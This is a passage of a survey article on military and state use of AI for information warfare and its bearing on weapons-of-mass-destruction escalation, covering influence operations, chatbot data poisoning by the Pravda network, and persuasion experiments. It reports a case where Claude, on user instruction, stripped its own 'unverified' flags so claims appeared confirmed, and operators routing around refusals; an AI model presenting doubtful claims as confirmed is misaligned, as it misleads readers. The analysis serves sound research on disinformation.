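# Military use of AI for information warfare and in conflicts involving weapons of mass destruction

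## What the terms mean and where AI enters

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to write propaganda, search intelligence and advise commanders. Some may also use it in work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for which "weapons of mass destruction" is an older and looser name. Specialists mostly study these activities separately, but they all bear on the question of how a falsehood that AI made or helped to spread could bring a state closer to using such a weapon.

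For a false claim to lead to an attack, a person would have to fabricate it or software would have to produce it by mistake. The claim would then have to reach someone who can order an attack, or a public that can press that person to act, and survive any checks long enough for someone to act on it. No publicly known case has completed this sequence, but parts of it have probably occurred. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports, citing CNN's anonymous sources, that US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in 2026 after an analyst's chatbot misidentified its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons.

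### Information warfare, influence operations and synthetic media

Information warfare is the use and manipulation of information to gain an advantage over an adversary. Governments have not agreed on a more exact definition. Pauwels (2024), in *Preparing for Next-Generation Information Warfare with Generative AI*, points out that even within the US, the Navy treats information as raw data and signals, while the Department of Defense also includes the narratives that shape how people see events. The US government has no official definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the most important parts of information warfare are influence and deception. Cyberattacks matter when they support either one, for instance when intruders break into a news agency's website to plant a story.

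An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to change what a foreign or domestic audience believes or does. It need not involve lies. The same guide separates propaganda, which promotes an idea and may be true, from disinformation, which is deliberately false, and misinformation, which is false but shared by people who believe it. A single claim can move between these categories. For example, an intelligence service might invent a chemical attack (disinformation), a frightened resident might share the story (misinformation), and a minister might then quote the resident. An analyst who believes a chatbot's mistake and forwards it also spreads misinformation, even though nobody meant to deceive.

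Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video made or altered with AI. A deepfake is a synthetic item that falsely depicts a real person or event. Pauwels describes a fake recording that circulated on Facebook two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a party leader and a journalist seemed to discuss buying votes. Plenty of disinformation is not synthetic, such as a genuine photograph of an old explosion captioned with a new date.

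Russian and Chinese doctrine defines information warfare more broadly than Western doctrine does. Russian military writers use the term *informatsionnoe protivoborstvo*, or "information confrontation". NATO StratCom COE, the alliance's research centre for strategic communications, describes it as a permanent struggle between great powers, in peace as well as war, that includes disinformation, electronic jamming, cyberattacks and even physical force. *Russia's Concept of Information Confrontation, a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) adds sabotage and a second front at home, where the aim is to keep the regime stable. "Reflexive control", a technique inherited from the Soviet Union, bears directly on decisions about war. A state feeds its opponent selected information so that the opponent does what that state wants, apparently by free choice.

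Russia, China and their Central Asian partners also agreed on a definition in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security*, signed in 2009. It defines information war as a confrontation between states that includes damaging information systems, manipulating whole populations psychologically and "forcing the state to take decisions in the interest of the opposing party". An annex lists attacks on the command of air and missile defences that leave a state unable to defend itself as one form of the threat. Elsewhere it lists information that harms another state's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". The agreement thus covers both foreign journalism and interference with missile defence. More recently, the US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025)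 judges that China concluded from the war in Ukraine that it must control the story of a conflict both at home and abroad.

Analysts can easily overstate the contrast, especially when describing the other side's doctrine. NATO StratCom COE acknowledges that NATO's "information environment" is not that different from Russia's "information space", and US doctrine also covers attacks on networks and activity short of war. The clearer differences are that Western governments keep a legal line between peace and war and generally do not count their citizens' opinions among the things that information security protects. One government could therefore treat a foreign broadcaster's report of a chemical attack as news, while another treats it as a hostile act.

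### Four kinds of weapon

Chemical weapons poison people. Biological weapons spread disease or use toxins from living things. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material. The best-known design, the dirty bomb, scatters it with ordinary explosives and causes no nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons release energy from atomic nuclei in a blast. The differences in the table below matter more than differences in destructive power to anyone trying to tell a true report from a false one.

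| Weapon | Visibility of effects | Speed of confirmation | Main treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Symptoms within minutes to hours, depending on the agent | Days to weeks for laboratory results; far longer to establish who did it | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993): a ban, with inspectors |
| Biological | Illness after days or weeks, often resembling a natural outbreak | Days to identify the organism; months or more to show that someone released it | Biological Weapons Convention (1972): a ban, without inspectors |
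| Radiological | An obvious blast if there is a bomb; radiation itself is invisible | Minutes to hours once someone brings a detector | No treaty devoted to banning them |
| Nuclear | Unmistakable | Minutes for an explosion; a warning of incoming missiles may stay uncertain until they land | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) limits possession; a 2017 treaty bans the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined |

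Biological weapons leave the most room for falsehood. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health officials at first blamed the restaurants' food handlers, and the attack came to light only about a year later. People can as easily be encouraged to see an attack where there was none. During the COVID-19 pandemic, as Pauwels recounts, Russian and Iranian outlets spread the story that the virus was an American weapon, and no quick test could have disproved it to people inclined to believe it.

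With chemical weapons, confirming that an attack happened and identifying the attacker are separate problems. After the deaths in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, international inspectors took almost eleven months to publish their final findings on whether someone had used a toxic chemical, and nearly five years to name the Syrian air force as responsible. The use of a dirty bomb is simpler to verify, since radiation detectors are common. An accusation that someone is about to use one, such as Russia's against Ukraine in October 2022, is harder to check because investigators have to look for a plan instead of contamination.

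Seismic stations, satellites and local residents would almost immediately disprove a false report of a nuclear explosion in a city. A false warning of incoming missiles is more dangerous because it can do harm even if leaders believe it only briefly. A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine close to the coast takes less. Leaders who fear losing their own weapons on the ground might feel they have to decide within that time whether to launch them.

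### Escalation and nuclear command

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, such as the use of more violent weapons or the involvement of more targets or countries. Leaders often escalate on purpose to force an opponent to back down. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately takes an action without realizing that it will escalate the conflict.

In a hypothetical crisis between two nuclear-armed neighbours, the first state fears an air raid and moves its mobile missile launchers out of their base and into a forest. The second sees the empty base on satellite images. Its officers know that launchers also leave their base before an attack, so they put their own missiles on alert, which the first state then sees. Neither government wanted to threaten a nuclear strike. If a forged recording then surfaces in which the first state's president appears to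 order one, the innocent explanation for the satellite images becomes much harder to believe, even though the images are still accurate.

The same ambiguity can arise in real operations. *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk*, a 2026 essay by Wan, discusses the Ukrainian drone attack of June 2025, which Wan says damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers. Ukraine was fighting a conventional war, but such bombers are also part of Russia's nuclear forces. Wan argues that the outcome could have been far worse if Moscow had concluded that the West was deliberately using Ukraine to weaken those forces. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so the case shows that the ambiguity exists, but not how close anyone came to acting on it.

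Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the people, procedures and systems that warn leaders of an attack, carry their orders and direct nuclear forces. They include satellites and radars, the officers who interpret what the radars detect, and the links that connect a president to a submarine. Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, expect that AI could give such systems a better picture of events, but warn of unreliable outputs and cyberattack. Wan thinks that diplomats have focused too narrowly on AI inside NC3, and that the growing overlap between conventional and nuclear forces is arguably the greater concern. His criticism has some force for the study of falsehood, because a forged video can reach a head of government through television or an adviser's telephone without passing through any nuclear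 system.

### Language models and sensor classifiers

A large language model is a program that predicts text. During training, it processes a very large amount of writing, estimates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next one more probable. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each calculated from the words before it. After this initial training, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people find useful. To answer a question, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats.

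That product does not measure whether the text is true. When thousands of documents repeat a fact, the likely continuation is usually true. The training text offers little guidance on an obscure fact, such as the contents of one shipping container, so a wrong answer in the right form can be as probable as the right one. The prose stays fluent even then, because grammar and tone are regular across billions of sentences. Training can make this worse if it rewards a confident guess more than an admission of ignorance. Researchers call these errors hallucinations.

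Newer systems make fewer of these errors when they can look up information. Reinhold and colleagues describe models that handle several kinds of media and retrieve information from the internet as they run. This is a risk in wartime because an adversary can write some of what the model retrieves.

Older military software that sorts sensor data works differently. This software, called a classifier, takes a reading, such as heat detected by a satellite, and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as "missile launch" or "no launch", often with a score. Many classifiers also use neural networks, and their inner workings can be just as hard to explain. But engineers can test a classifier on thousands of readings whose correct labels they already have and count the mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless reading in 100,000, a sensor network that takes a million harmless readings a day would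 raise ten false alarms daily. That is a serious defect, but officers can plan for it, for example by requiring radar to confirm what the satellite detected.

A language model has no fixed list of answers, as a classifier does, so a good score on one set of questions is weaker evidence that it will answer the next one correctly. A classifier's false alarm is a wrong label, while a language model can present its mistake in a whole paragraph with reasons, technical names and an apparent source. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is probably harder to resist in that form. A language model can also summarise what several classifiers have reported, and the summary may omit a low score that should have worried the reader.

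### Three points of entry

In information warfare and conflicts involving weapons of mass destruction, people can use AI to create messages for an audience, produce assessments for commanders, and help develop the weapons. The risks and the quality of the evidence differ among these uses.

Messages are the easiest to observe, because they have to be widely seen to work. According to a Pentagon document quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), companies including Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei are developing AI that generates text, images, audio and video. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on China, which DefenseScoop also quotes, Beijing sees "cognitive domain operations", meaning efforts to shape what people think and decide, as a key part of its pressure on Taiwan. Together, these findings suggest that China has the capacity and motive to use AI in such operations, but they do not establish that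 any particular company's model has been used in one. Wan reports that a large amount of AI-generated content circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. According to an analysis by Nabiya Khan, Kaushik Raj and Zenith Khan that Wan quotes, such campaigns aim to justify retaliation and push both governments towards harder positions. Investigators can collect these posts, and researchers can test in experiments whether they persuade people. Because the audience does not command the missiles, the danger is mostly indirect.

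A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information, or proposes options, for a human who decides. Reinhold and colleagues cite the Gospel, a program Israel has used to analyse surveillance data and preselect targets in Gaza, and a US project intended to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Such a cut leaves less time in which someone might notice a mistake.

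The evidence here comes largely from leaks, official inquiries and simulations, because armed forces keep the systems and their failures secret. A military that uses AI can still make wrong assessments for other reasons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* concerns a missile strike on an Iranian school that killed an estimated 120 children, in a war in which US forces reportedly used AI for target selection on a large scale for the first time. But the main failures investigators found were an analyst's note that others missed and databases that did not exchange information.

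AI that helps develop weapons acts more slowly, by changing which weapons exist and who can make them. Pauwels argues that generative AI is already spreading expert knowledge to states and armed groups that lacked it, including the practical know-how that scientists used to pass on in person. Reinhold and colleagues are more guarded about biology and call for a nuanced, evidence-based view of the risk. Much of the public evidence comes from tests of what models can explain or help a person do. Many of these tests involve novices, who have far less expertise and equipment than a state with trained scientists and its own laboratories. AI's role in weapons development also affects what governments believe about their rivals, because a government convinced that AI has made biological weapons easy to develop will need less proof that a rival has them.

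## How states run influence operations with AI

States mostly use AI to do familiar influence work with fewer people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used Claude, the company's language model. Several operators had added the model to an existing newsroom or propaganda office. Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, and the largest audiences belonged to state media that already had radio or television channels. A government can now easily write a convincing false claim, but it still struggles to reach people who trust the source.

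### The stages of an operation

An operation usually begins with research on its audience. Propagandists used to read the local press, commission polls and hire people who knew the language. A model can now sort personal and electoral data in bulk. Anthropic found that BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, had used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to exploit tensions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 constituencies. But Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Document*, warns that AI may give officers studying an unfamiliar country the answer they already want to hear. Propagandists who plan on a commercial AI service also risk exposure, because the company's investigators may see the plan before anything is posted.

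Influence operations once needed a large staff to write and translate. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" that interfered in the 2016 US election, employed hundreds of people. By contrast, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a single Claude account at LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and the operators sometimes had the same story rewritten with opposite political slants for different readers. Investigators noticed signs of coordination in September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Operations that use AI also still make language errors. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed research institute whose website called Germany's former "traffic light" government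 the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

Propagandists have long recaptioned old photographs and hired actors, and AI now lets them copy a particular person's voice. In a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload, operators took a journalist's genuine video report and added a montage with a false message, apparently in the same journalist's voice. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) infers the use of AI from how closely the voices match. The journalist can disown such a fake, and anyone can compare it with the original, but many viewers will never see the correction. Microsoft counted more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, more than twice as many as in July 2024, although some of the increase may reflect better detection.

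Operators also need the opinions they spread to appear to come from real people. An employee with stolen photographs might once have run a handful of accounts, whereas the Istanbul company's platform managed about 1,000 on X. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more elaborate persona, "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose byline appeared on articles that a ChatGPT user, probably Russian, had generated for African news sites. OpenAI found the name on 53 articles. Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in Norwegian research records, and his photograph matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

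The evidence is mixed on whether AI can sustain a false persona in conversation. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google had not seen anyone successfully deploy interactive bots in a live influence campaign. Anthropic, however, documents a case that comes close. People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and discuss politics with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise the account was AI-assisted, but Anthropic does not report that any of them changed their minds.

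AI has changed distribution much less. OpenAI found that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian military blogging network, had generated seven tweets with one prompt. Six accounts on X each posted one of them. The tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, the most of the six, while the tweet from an account with 827 followers got 57, the fewest. The use of AI cannot explain the gap, since the same model generated all the tweets, but this was not a controlled experiment because the texts and audiences differed.

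Finally, operators measure the response and adjust. Staff used to compile figures for clients by hand. Models now build their dashboards and edit their reports, but the figures may still be misleading. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, which Anthropic could not verify. The platform also had a setting for how many artificial views a target should receive, so a client could mistake purchased activity for public support.

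### Russia

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that has spread staged scandals since 2023. Typically, someone posing as a whistleblower tells an invented story on video, a website that imitates a local newspaper reports it, and pro-Russian influencers share the report. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, attributed 77 such efforts to the operation between August 2023 and March 2025. Some of the videos feature hired actors, so AI is only part of the method, and its contribution is clearer in the supporting articles. Researchers at Clemson University found that DCWeekly, a website in this chain, published more, on a wider range of subjects, after its operators adopted language models in 2023.

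Russian state media have less need to disguise themselves, because they already have an audience. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users prepared material for such outlets. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, spread defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 election. Several outlets repeated the same stories, so readers could mistake repetition for independent confirmation. An employee of a Russian state-owned outlet used Claude to write captions and scripts from newswires and from statements by the Defence Ministry and the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, and at least one item went on air.

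In a case that Anthropic ties to Russian state media, Claude flagged claims as unverified, but readers never saw these warnings because the user told Claude to remove them and present everything as confirmed.

A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station founded in 2017 by the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Anthropic links the operator to a former Wagner influence branch that the SVR is thought to have taken over in 2023. The operator also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored employees' articles for political content, and forged documents from the Ministry of Defence and the gendarmerie. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them. The operator attributed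 the claims to anonymous sources instead and continued the operation.

Other Russian projects depend even less on AI-generated writing. The fake research institute with the "Svetofor" error called itself the International Burke Institute and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles that the site attributed to its experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to promote the site on social media. Their posts typically had few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

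Rybar has a much larger audience, with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. A user connected with Rybar also asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for political interference in Africa. The most ambitious proposal had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI could not find activity on the ground that matched the proposals.

In the occupied parts of Ukraine, by contrast, the aim is to make residents think that their neighbours accept Russian rule. UNITED24 Media's *Kremlin Deploys AI Bots to Flood Telegram With Propaganda* reports that two research groups, OpenMinds and the Digital Forensic Research Lab, found more than 3,600 AI-driven accounts commenting in local Telegram channels. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian government outlet, but the research groups conducted the investigation themselves. Comments under local news may be more influential than their view counts suggest, because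 people use them to judge what others nearby believe.

### China

The most detailed recent account of a Chinese operation comes from OpenAI's February 2026 report, which describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked the model to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics. Some of these operations matched Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts that Meta attributed in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user claimed that 300 people worked on such operations in one province and mentioned similar teams elsewhere.

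In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, but it refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which suggests that the operation had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on several sites, along with memes that linked Takaichi to the far right. In November, accounts began using a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag, probably because someone had noticed that the original was clumsy. The change did little good, and none of the videos OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had more than four views.

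According to another status report, the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, had passed the modest threshold of 300 shares or comments. This figure is more credible than most self-reported results because it makes the unit look bad.

A campaign can fail with the public and still hurt its targets. The user described operators who posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident, and others who forged US county court documents to get an account removed. OpenAI could not confirm either episode. It did find traces of a 2023 campaign that used a false obituary and photographs of a gravestone to convince people that the activist Jie Lijian had died. A forgery meant for one reader, such as a company's complaints department, does not need a mass audience. The same would be true of a forged document slipped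 to an intelligence service.

The user also claimed that provincial teams had experimented with Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Anyone can download these open-weight models and run them privately. OpenAI could not verify the claim, but if true, it would provide some of the evidence missing from the Pentagon's list of Chinese companies with suitable technology.

Much of the public concern about Chinese capabilities rests on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The Intercept, citing The New York Times, says the documents describe a system that monitors social media and quickly writes replies supporting the Chinese government's views. The Times also reported that GoLaxy had run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and collected data on members of Congress. GoLaxy denied to the Times that it had built a bot network. The documents are better evidence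 of what GoLaxy wanted to sell than that the system works, since a company may exaggerate when promoting its product.

Contractors take part in state influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) attributes one group of accounts to staff who probably worked at a private technology company with provincial government clients. The operators posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills, often linking to genuine news stories. They were trying to amplify a worry that many Americans already had, but hardly anyone responded.

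### Iran and its opponents

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) lists Iran, Russia and China as the three leading sources of the foreign influence networks it removes. Anthropic connected three Iranian operations to named state bodies: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a regional office for Islamic propaganda in Mashhad, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. Their staff used Claude for office work, including doctrine manuals, target lists and organisational plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. A "content factory" linked to Mashhad used dozens of activists to repackage the security services' public reports under personas with no visible connection to the services. Its paid campaigns reached more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

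During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the network attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including the RAND Corporation and Brookings. Someone linked to the Bina Observatory also wrote messages in the voice of a spokesman for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. In wartime this is more serious than inventing a blogger, because foreign governments study an IRGC spokesman's words for signs of what Iran will do next, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a commander approved them.

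Iranian networks also posed as foreigners. Meta's March 2026 report included an Iran-linked network aimed at Azerbaijan. The network had 367 Facebook accounts, according to Novruz's *Meta removes Iran-linked network targeting Azerbaijan in latest threat report* (2026). In August Meta disclosed a smaller network of invented Americans, including students and graphic designers. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) reports 31 Instagram accounts, with about 79,400 combined followers, and four Facebook accounts. Neither source establishes how much of the content was AI-generated.

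The Forward reports that Cyabra, a company that sells fake-account detection, found a different group of AI-generated personas taking part in British political debate. During an earlier war, they stopped posting for 16 days when the fighting with Israel disrupted Iranian communications, then returned with openly pro-Iranian material. The gap is good circumstantial evidence that the operators were in Iran. Cyabra's claim that the accounts had reached more than 200 million people deserves more caution, since such totals often count everyone who might have seen a post.

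Iran has also been a target. *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (Schneier, 2025) relays an assessment by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, that an Israeli government body, or a contractor under its close supervision, was running a covert campaign on X. The main evidence was an apparently AI-generated video of an explosion at the gates of Tehran's Evin Prison, which the network posted in June 2025 while Israel was bombing the prison. Citizen Lab argued that the timing pointed to advance knowledge of the strike, which is a reasonable inference but not an established fact. Because the bombing was real, a viewer who checked only whether Israel had attacked the prison would have found apparent confirmation of the false footage.

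### The United States

In August 2025 The Intercept reported on a document from US Special Operations Command listing technology that the command hopes to buy within five to seven years. The command wants groups of AI agents, each with its own role, to "increase the scale of influence operations" aimed at foreign audiences. The software would collect online posts, analyse them and reply. It would also "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material that friendly voices could cite. The command also wants the system to have access to the profiles and networks of people who try to discredit its messages, so that the system can write something to influence each of them individually. Planners would test campaigns beforehand on simulated societies. The list also includes deepfakes, which the command had already sought in 2023.

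Dan Lessard, a spokesman for the command, confirmed that it was pursuing AI for such work. He said that Pentagon rules require human oversight and that the operations do not target the American public. Neither the document nor his reply shows that the command had bought the system, let alone used it. The requested system resembles what GoLaxy's documents reportedly offer, and both the request and those documents should be treated as evidence of intent.

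Earlier American operations are better documented. In 2022 researchers exposed Twitter and Facebook accounts that spread anti-Russian and anti-Iranian messages. According to The Intercept, US Central Command had secretly run them. Some used AI-generated faces, but the accounts attracted little interest. Reuters reported in 2024 that the Pentagon had also run a secret campaign against China's Sinovac vaccine, which the World Health Organization considered safe and effective. The campaign aimed to undermine China's influence during the pandemic and did not require a language model.

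Experts disagree about the new plans. William Marcellino of RAND told The Intercept that Chinese and Russian campaigns on this scale probably require an AI response on the same scale. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, replies that offensive and defensive uses rely on the same technology, and that an adversary could hijack an automated campaign or the software could publish something its owners never intended. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, distinguishes campaigns aimed at whole populations from battlefield deception, and is untroubled by making foreign soldiers expect a raid on the wrong day. That kind of deception reaches few people and is soon over. A campaign aimed at a whole population reaches more people, lasts longer, and can spread back to American readers despite legal prohibitions.

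### Other states and firms for hire

Anthropic also linked, with high confidence, a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator controlled about 300 false influencer accounts and created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver as independent witnesses at a session of the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the Emirates. Anthropic could not confirm whether the material reached its intended audiences. Google has also seen operators from Saudi Arabia use its tools to produce political material.

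Commercial firms make influence operations harder to trace to a state. If investigators can identify only the contractor, any state that paid for the work can deny involvement. The French agency behind the 70 news sites published 318 articles about Congo, which mostly supported the Congolese government's position. Anthropic suspected that the agency had a client with a stake in the conflict but found no evidence that any government had directed the work. In the Malaysian case, the Istanbul company pursued a contract with the national communications regulator, apparently without success.

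### What the companies can see

AI companies and social media platforms see different parts of an operation. Anthropic can see someone use Claude to plan a campaign, but not what happens to the text afterward. Meta can see the accounts and their followers, but often cannot tell which model wrote a post. If a careful operator runs an open-weight model on private computers, neither company can detect the operation until there is suspicious activity on the accounts.

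The known cases are not a fair sample. They include many careless people, such as the Iranian users who hid their locations behind foreign phone numbers and then told Claude where they worked. Anthropic also says that it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones, and it stopped some of them before they could build an audience. Low engagement in these cases therefore does not show that AI-assisted propaganda fails in general.

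Commercial and national interests may also affect which cases the companies report. In its report on the data-centre campaign, OpenAI defends an industry it depends on, although it gave the campaign the lowest possible rating for reach. None of the cases in these 2026 reports from OpenAI and Anthropic is a US government operation. That may be because the US military does not use their public services for such work, or because the companies do not look for it or do not publish what they find.

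Both companies rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution. Category One means the content stayed in one community on one platform, Category Four means mainstream media carried it, and Category Six means it led to a policy response or a call for violence. The scale measures how far a message travelled but not whether readers believed it, which researchers study with persuasion experiments.

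| Operation | Likely origin | Category | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on data centres and tariffs | China | One | OpenAI |
| 70 fake news sites | French company, client unknown | Two | Anthropic |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | Three, lower end | OpenAI |
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Iran | Three | Anthropic |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | United Arab Emirates | Three | Anthropic |
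| Rybar content | Russia | Three, top end | OpenAI |
| "Manuel Godsin" articles | Russia | Four, lower end | OpenAI |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Russia | Four | Anthropic |

No operation in the table reached Category Six, the only level at which a falsehood directly affects a government's decisions. Both operations in Category Four reached that level through established news outlets.

### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

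Propaganda may reach people through a chatbot even if nobody visits the site that published it. A claim repeated on thousands of pages may enter a model's training text, or a chatbot may find it while searching the web for an answer. If reputable outlets have never covered the claim, leaving what researchers call a data void, the search may return only the propaganda.

The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated that they published at least 3.6 million articles a year. It suggested that the articles might be meant for the programs that collect text for AI models, a practice it called "LLM grooming". The volume and the lack of readers fit that explanation, but they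 would also fit a network run by a contractor whose pay depends on output.

Tests of the effect have produced different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, took 15 false stories from the Pravda network and asked ten chatbots about each in three ways, from a neutral question to a request for help spreading the story. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in about 33% of the 450 answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports that four chatbots, given a different set of questions, repeated disinformation in only 5% of answers. About 8% of answers referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was doubtful.

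The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked only about stories the network was known to have spread, and some of its prompts invited a false answer. Alyukov and colleagues found that references to the network clustered around obscure claims that better sources had ignored, which suggests data voids (gaps in reliable coverage) more than successful manipulation of the models. In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation in London, reported that it had put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots. About 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, and slanted questions drew such citations more often than neutral ones.

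All three tests used models that developers have since replaced, so the percentages no longer apply to current systems. The underlying weakness is harder to fix because, in the first hours after an alleged chemical attack, the people who invented the story may be the only ones who have written about it. Even a better model that searches the web will then find their version first.

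## How far AI-written propaganda changes opinion

Researchers usually test whether a message changes opinions by randomly assigning people to receive either the message or something unrelated, then asking both groups the same questions. AI models are very persuasive when people agree to read an article or hold a conversation, but they had almost no effect in a large experiment that followed people through eight weeks of everyday chatbot use. A government trying to sway a foreign public usually faces conditions more like those in that experiment.

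### Conversations and articles

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people talked by text with a human or an AI model. In the first three, each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner who argued in favour, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political subject.

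| Who argued the case | Rise in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the subjects, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. During the coaching they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

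The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Opinions changed more in conversations with more factual claims, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants whose partners made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect them of lying. A propagandist therefore loses little by inventing facts, at least when nobody else is there to correct them.

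In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. When the researchers surveyed participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

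Voters' views of presidential candidates seem harder to shift. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes US trials in which a six-minute conversation moved support by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, which is still a large effect for political persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

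An earlier experiment used news articles, which are closer than conversations to most of the propaganda states produce. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021 for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3, an early language model, write others on the same subjects. One of the original articles claimed that the United States had faked reports of a Syrian chemical attack to justify striking an air base.

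Averaged across the six subjects, 24.4% of people who had not read an article agreed with its main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. When a fluent English speaker improved the instructions and picked the best of three attempts, agreement reached 52.7%. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, but propaganda written by people was already about as persuasive as GPT-3's. The main benefit to a propagandist was that using GPT-3 took so little human work.

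### Eight weeks of covert argument

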